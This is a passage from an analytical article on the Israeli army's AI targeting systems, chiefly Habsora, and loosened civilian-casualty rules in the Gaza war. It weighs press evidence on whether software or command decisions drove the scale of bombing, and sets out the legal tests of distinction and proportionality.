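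The IDF argued in a statement to The Washington Post that the more effectively it compiles information, the more accurate the process becomes. That is plausible if analysts use the time they save to check targets more carefully. The Jerusalem Post's account suggests that they used at least some of it to pursue lower-level targets that staff would once have ignored, and the directorate source's testimony suggests that the pressure was to produce more targets. Mimran, who supports the military use of AI, called it a "game-changer" for pace but did not think it was one for quality.

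The army seems to have taken some of the criticism seriously. Ynet's *Man replaced by machine* reports that after 7 October Unit 8200 increased its efforts to recruit Arabic-speaking analysts, including people to evaluate and critique its AI systems.

### From finding targets to planning strikes

Israel continued to push for speed in its wars with Iran. In March 2026, Ynetnews reported that the number of Iranian targets had grown by hundreds of percent since the 12-day war of June 2025. The article attributes the growth to months of work by larger intelligence teams and does not mention AI. It also says that during the fighting the army struck dozens of targets it had not previously defined as objectives.

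The clearest claims about software in the Iran war concern attack planning, which Col. Rotem Beshi, who heads a military data unit, said begins after intelligence staff have found a target. He said a new system called LOCHEM helped set priorities and plan whole waves of attacks. According to All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war*, LOCHEM cut the time needed to gather data for operational decisions from several days to hours, and sometimes to minutes.

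## High-rises, family homes and what can be attributed to the system

+972 Magazine's sources described four categories of target, which differ in how directly they contribute to fighting. Tactical targets are standard military ones, such as armed cells, weapons stores, rocket launchers and headquarters. Underground targets are mainly tunnels. Hamas dug many of them beneath neighbourhoods, so a strike on one can bring down the homes above. Power targets are high-rises in city centres and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices. Operatives' homes are private residences that the air force destroys to kill one resident it suspects of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

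A building can belong to more than one category. A tower with a tunnel under it and a Hamas member storing rockets on the sixth floor could belong to all four. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell from the rubble why the army attacked a building.

### Power targets

Three intelligence sources who had planned or carried out strikes on power targets in earlier wars told +972 Magazine that the aim was to create "civil pressure" by shocking residents, who would then put pressure on Hamas. The target file still had to contain something military. One source said they were told to look for high-rises with "half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas", perhaps a spokesperson's office, and came to see that floor as an excuse for destroying the building. Another said that there would always be such a floor, but that it rarely had enough military value to justify destroying a whole tower.

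Israeli officials have sometimes said similar things in public. After the air force destroyed four tall buildings in the last four days of the 2014 war, the security establishment said it wanted to show Palestinians that "nothing is immune anymore" and to push Hamas towards a ceasefire. The magazine traces the idea to the Dahiya doctrine, which Gadi Eizenkot, later chief of staff, developed from the 2006 Lebanon war. The doctrine calls for disproportionate force against civilian and government infrastructure to deter a guerrilla group and make the population press it to stop fighting. The connection is partly the magazine's inference, although one source called the automated mass production of targets a realisation of the doctrine.

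Before October 2023, army protocol allowed strikes on power targets only when the buildings were empty. Staff phoned the residents, fired warning missiles and watched by drone as people left, which took two to three hours. One source said that people compiling these targets never worried about civilian deaths because they assumed the number "would always be zero". A target file prepared on that assumption would be dangerous to use without evacuating the building first.

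Israel struck nine power targets in the 2021 war, all of them high-rises. On 11 October 2023, the IDF Spokesperson said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets struck in the first five days of the new war were power targets. That is almost 150 times as many in less than half the time, so the army had probably begun to use the term more broadly. It counted 312 power targets in the Al-Furqan neighbourhood alone, which is unlikely to have had that many towers and public buildings. The spokesperson said some of the strikes had damaged assets that armed groups used "inside residential buildings", which could mean ordinary apartment blocks. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, said every attack had a legitimate military target, but that the air force had hit whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". The figure of 1,329 is therefore good evidence that the army classified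 about half its early targets as power targets, but weaker evidence that it chose each one to put pressure on civilians.

The destruction of the Al-Taj tower shows how little outsiders can learn about a particular strike. On 25 October 2023, Israel bombed the 12-storey residential building in Gaza City while families were inside. Residents told +972 Magazine that there was no warning and that about 120 people were buried under the ruins. One resident, Yousef Amar Sharaf, wrote that the strike had killed 37 members of his family, including his parents, wife and sons.

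The magazine assumes that towers like Al-Taj were power targets. The army could also have been aiming at a tunnel or at someone in one of the flats, and it did not answer questions about particular attacks. Kingsley (2024) reported in the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that mid-ranking officers could at that time risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike, and that strikes endangering more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or sometimes politicians. If officers followed those rules at Al-Taj, either someone senior accepted a very high toll or the collateral damage estimate was far too low. No public evidence shows whether Habsora suggested the building.

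### Family homes and "Collateral Damage 5"

Five sources told +972 Magazine that the target file for a private home includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. Commanders set a general limit on that number. When the directive is "Collateral Damage 5", staff may act on every file with an estimate of five or fewer. A security official who worked on earlier operations said the army did not then regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members. A house marked "Collateral Damage 5" would get approval only if a senior commander was known to live there. The official understood second-hand that the army could now mark the home of any Hamas military operative.

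Kingsley gives much stronger evidence for that change, from military orders and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters, including at home among their relatives, and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The army has four levels of permitted risk: no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten and up to 20. In earlier wars, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that nobody else would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached ten, but under the new order 20 became standard. The Washington Post reports a lower figure of about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member, citing Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony.

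Raising the limit on expected civilian deaths increases the number of targets the army can attack, even if nobody finds a new one. Suppose the army has files on 1,000 homes. It expects an attack to kill no civilians at 100 of them, one to five at 300, six to ten at another 300, 11 to 20 at 200, and more than 20 at the last 100. With a limit of zero, the army can attack 100 of the homes. With a limit of five it can attack 400, and with a limit of 20 it can attack 900.

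A limit also protects civilians only to the extent that the estimate of how many are present is accurate. One of the magazine's sources said "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home", but 17 soldiers and officials described a cruder method to Kingsley. Officers routinely used phone and Wi-Fi activity to estimate what share of a neighbourhood's residents remained, and assumed that the same share had stayed in each building. If a fifth of the neighbourhood remained, they would estimate that about three people were in a house that had 16 residents before the war. In November 2023, Israel hit a house that had 16 residents before the war, in a largely emptied part of Gaza City. Two survivors said that 52 people were sheltering there and that at least 42 died. The army said it was trying to destroy a tunnel.

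These estimates are at the centre of the dispute over the film *NAZA*. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) concludes from interviews with 24 soldiers that the mass killing of civilians was "premeditated, calculated, and intentional". *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (Zlochin, 2026) replies that the system Abraham and Szor describe was designed to minimise casualties. *NAZA’s allegation of a system* (Grobman, 2026) argues that the estimates informed decisions but were not themselves decisions.

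The critics have a point, because an army has to estimate civilian deaths in order to limit them. But calling the estimates a safeguard does not justify the limit itself. Commanders, not the software, chose to raise it to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking fighter.

### What ties Habsora to each category

| Category | Evidence of a link to Habsora |
|---|---|
| Tactical targets | The Washington Post reports that algorithms feeding Habsora locate rockets and other military targets |
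| Underground targets | The Washington Post reports that they also locate tunnels |
| Power targets | Human Rights Watch reads press reports as saying that Habsora identifies them |
| Operatives' homes | Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Habsora recommends attacks on them |

The magazine's sources said that Habsora automatically recommends attacks on private homes where suspected operatives live. They also said that senior Hamas officials mostly go into tunnels when a war starts, so the homes Habsora helps find tend to belong to junior members.

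It is much less clear how many of the home strikes began with Habsora. The army first had to identify a resident as a suspect, and Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that it used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects. Kingsley describes Lavender as one of several databases that held suspects' phone numbers and home addresses, so officers could have compiled a list of homes without Habsora. He also reports that automated systems flagged phones that seemed to be near their owners' home addresses. He names Habsora as one of the army's automated systems but does not say whether it flagged the phones.

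The public evidence linking Habsora to power targets is weaker. The 2023 investigation discusses the two together, and its subtitle attributes the war's deadliness to both strikes on non-military targets and the AI system. But none of its quoted sources says that Habsora suggested a high-rise as a target. Human Rights Watch cites media reports for the connection and acknowledges that it could not document when or where the army used the tools.

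Habsora could well have suggested some power targets, since it looks for buildings with a possible military connection, which a power target needs. But one former intelligence official told the magazine that every building in Gaza has "something of Hamas in it". If so, staff who wanted to justify bombing a particular tower would have had little need for the software.

### Whether AI made the bombing possible

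The argument that AI enabled the bombing has two premises: that a shortage of targets had previously limited how much Israel could bomb, and that AI relieved the shortage. Ben Daniel takes this argument furthest, arguing that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start but could not have carried it out on this scale without AI.

His evidence for the first premise includes a cabinet exchange about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. The Israeli journalist Nahum Barnea reported the exchange in a newspaper, relying on unnamed sources. The Libertarian Institute's *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (2025) puts the figure at 1,500 a day, but a total of 1,500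 fits much better with the army's count of 2,687 after five days.

If the account is accurate, the supply of approved targets limited the air force at first. But Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets. Bring down buildings." A shortage of targets limits bombing only if the army insists on having them, and Netanyahu was reportedly telling it to bomb without them.

+972 Magazine's strike totals give the following daily rates:

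| War | Days | Targets struck | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first five days | 5 | 2,687 | 537 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

In the first 35 days, the army struck about three times as many targets per day as in the 2021 war. The rate was highest in the first five days, when the army could still draw on targets it had prepared before the war, and averaged about 410 a day over the next 30. Targets that Habsora found during the war therefore cannot explain most of the initial jump, though the system may have helped fill the target bank beforehand. Targets found during the war could help explain why the rate then fell so little. Israel already used Habsora in the 2021 war, but the daily rate was lower than in the 2012 war, which was fought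 without it.

There is good evidence that AI added targets. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force had gone through much of the existing list within days, and he reports that intelligence officers used automated systems to find more. That matches The Washington Post's account of Habsora refilling the target bank. Five officers said that many staff were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day, which goes further than the Targeting Directorate source's remark that staff were judged on how many targets they generated.

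Israel might have bombed almost as much without AI. The army could have assigned more analysts, struck the same places again or accepted weaker evidence. The Washington Post gives no total for the targets that Habsora added, so their share of the 15,000 that Israel struck in the first 35 days is unknown.

### What looser rules explain

The main rival explanation is that commanders allowed strikes they would previously have rejected. The order permitting up to 20 civilian deaths came within hours of the Hamas attack, before any shortage of targets. It also no longer required roof knocks, the small warning strikes that gave residents time to leave.

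Kingsley describes two strikes on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander. In 2014 the army phoned his neighbours and then used a roof knock, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. In October 2023 it gave no warning and killed him and 20 members of his family, according to his brother. Software may have helped to locate him that evening, but the army had known for years that he was a target, and the most important change for his family was the lack of warning.

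By 11 November 2023, at least 312 families in Gaza had lost ten or more members, compared with 20 in the whole 2014 war, according to UN data cited by +972 Magazine. That is nearly 16 times as many families, while Israel had struck 2.4 to 2.8 times as many targets, so the number of such families per target struck rose about sixfold. Fewer warnings, a higher limit on civilian deaths and displaced relatives crowding into the same house would all have this effect. AI could also have contributed by directing a larger share of strikes at homes. Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian harm, found that more than nine in ten of the women and children killed in October 2023 died in residential buildings.

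The bombing also slowed when the rules tightened. On 5 November 2023, the military leadership began requiring special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. By late January, officers needed it for nearly all such strikes. Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November, but under 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. The army was also trying to save ammunition, so the rules do not explain the whole decline. Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that access to AI determined how much Israel bombed.

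Looser rules and AI probably reinforced each other. The order of 7 October made tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters eligible for attack at home, and officers used software to find them faster. In the invented example of 1,000 homes, doubling the number of files would give officers 100 more homes to attack if the limit was zero, but 900 more if it was 20. Because the same software does far more damage under permissive rules, no fixed share of the bombing can be attributed to Habsora. But for the deaths in the first weeks, the evidence for the role of the rules is stronger than for that of the software, because Kingsley reports the orders themselves and when they took effect.

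### The legal tests and the army's replies

The principle of distinction requires an army to attack only military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as giving a warning when circumstances allow.

Human Rights Watch says attacking a building for its psychological effect has no accepted basis in the laws of war, so a power target must qualify as a military objective for some other reason. A fighter at home can be a lawful target, but the deaths of relatives and neighbours still count in the proportionality assessment.

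The army told +972 Magazine it had held more than 25,000 live phone conversations to warn people in or near targets, and had sent millions of recorded calls, texts and leaflets. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields. Some of the magazine's intelligence sources also said that Hamas often deliberately endangers civilians and tries to stop them from leaving. The army later told the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but that it had consistently followed the law in an "unprecedented" conflict. It also told The Washington Post that its AI tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

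The reply about warnings does not show that anyone warned the residents of Al-Taj. Tishler had also told reporters that the army no longer used roof knocks "where there is an enemy". If Hamas uses human shields, civilian deaths can be harder to avoid, but Israel must still weigh them.

The IDF says its procedures require a separate proportionality assessment for each strike. A limit of 20 is compatible with that if it only determines who may approve a strike, and the officer still judges whether killing the particular fighter justifies the expected deaths. But the magazine's source on "Collateral Damage 5" described the directive as permission to act on every file below the limit. If officers used it that way, they applied the limit instead of assessing each strike.

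Ben Daniel objects that assessing thousands of attacks one at a time reveals almost nothing about their overall result. The army did set a cumulative limit on 8 October 2023, when an order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, but it removed the limit two days later. Military officials described the order to Kingsley as a precaution.
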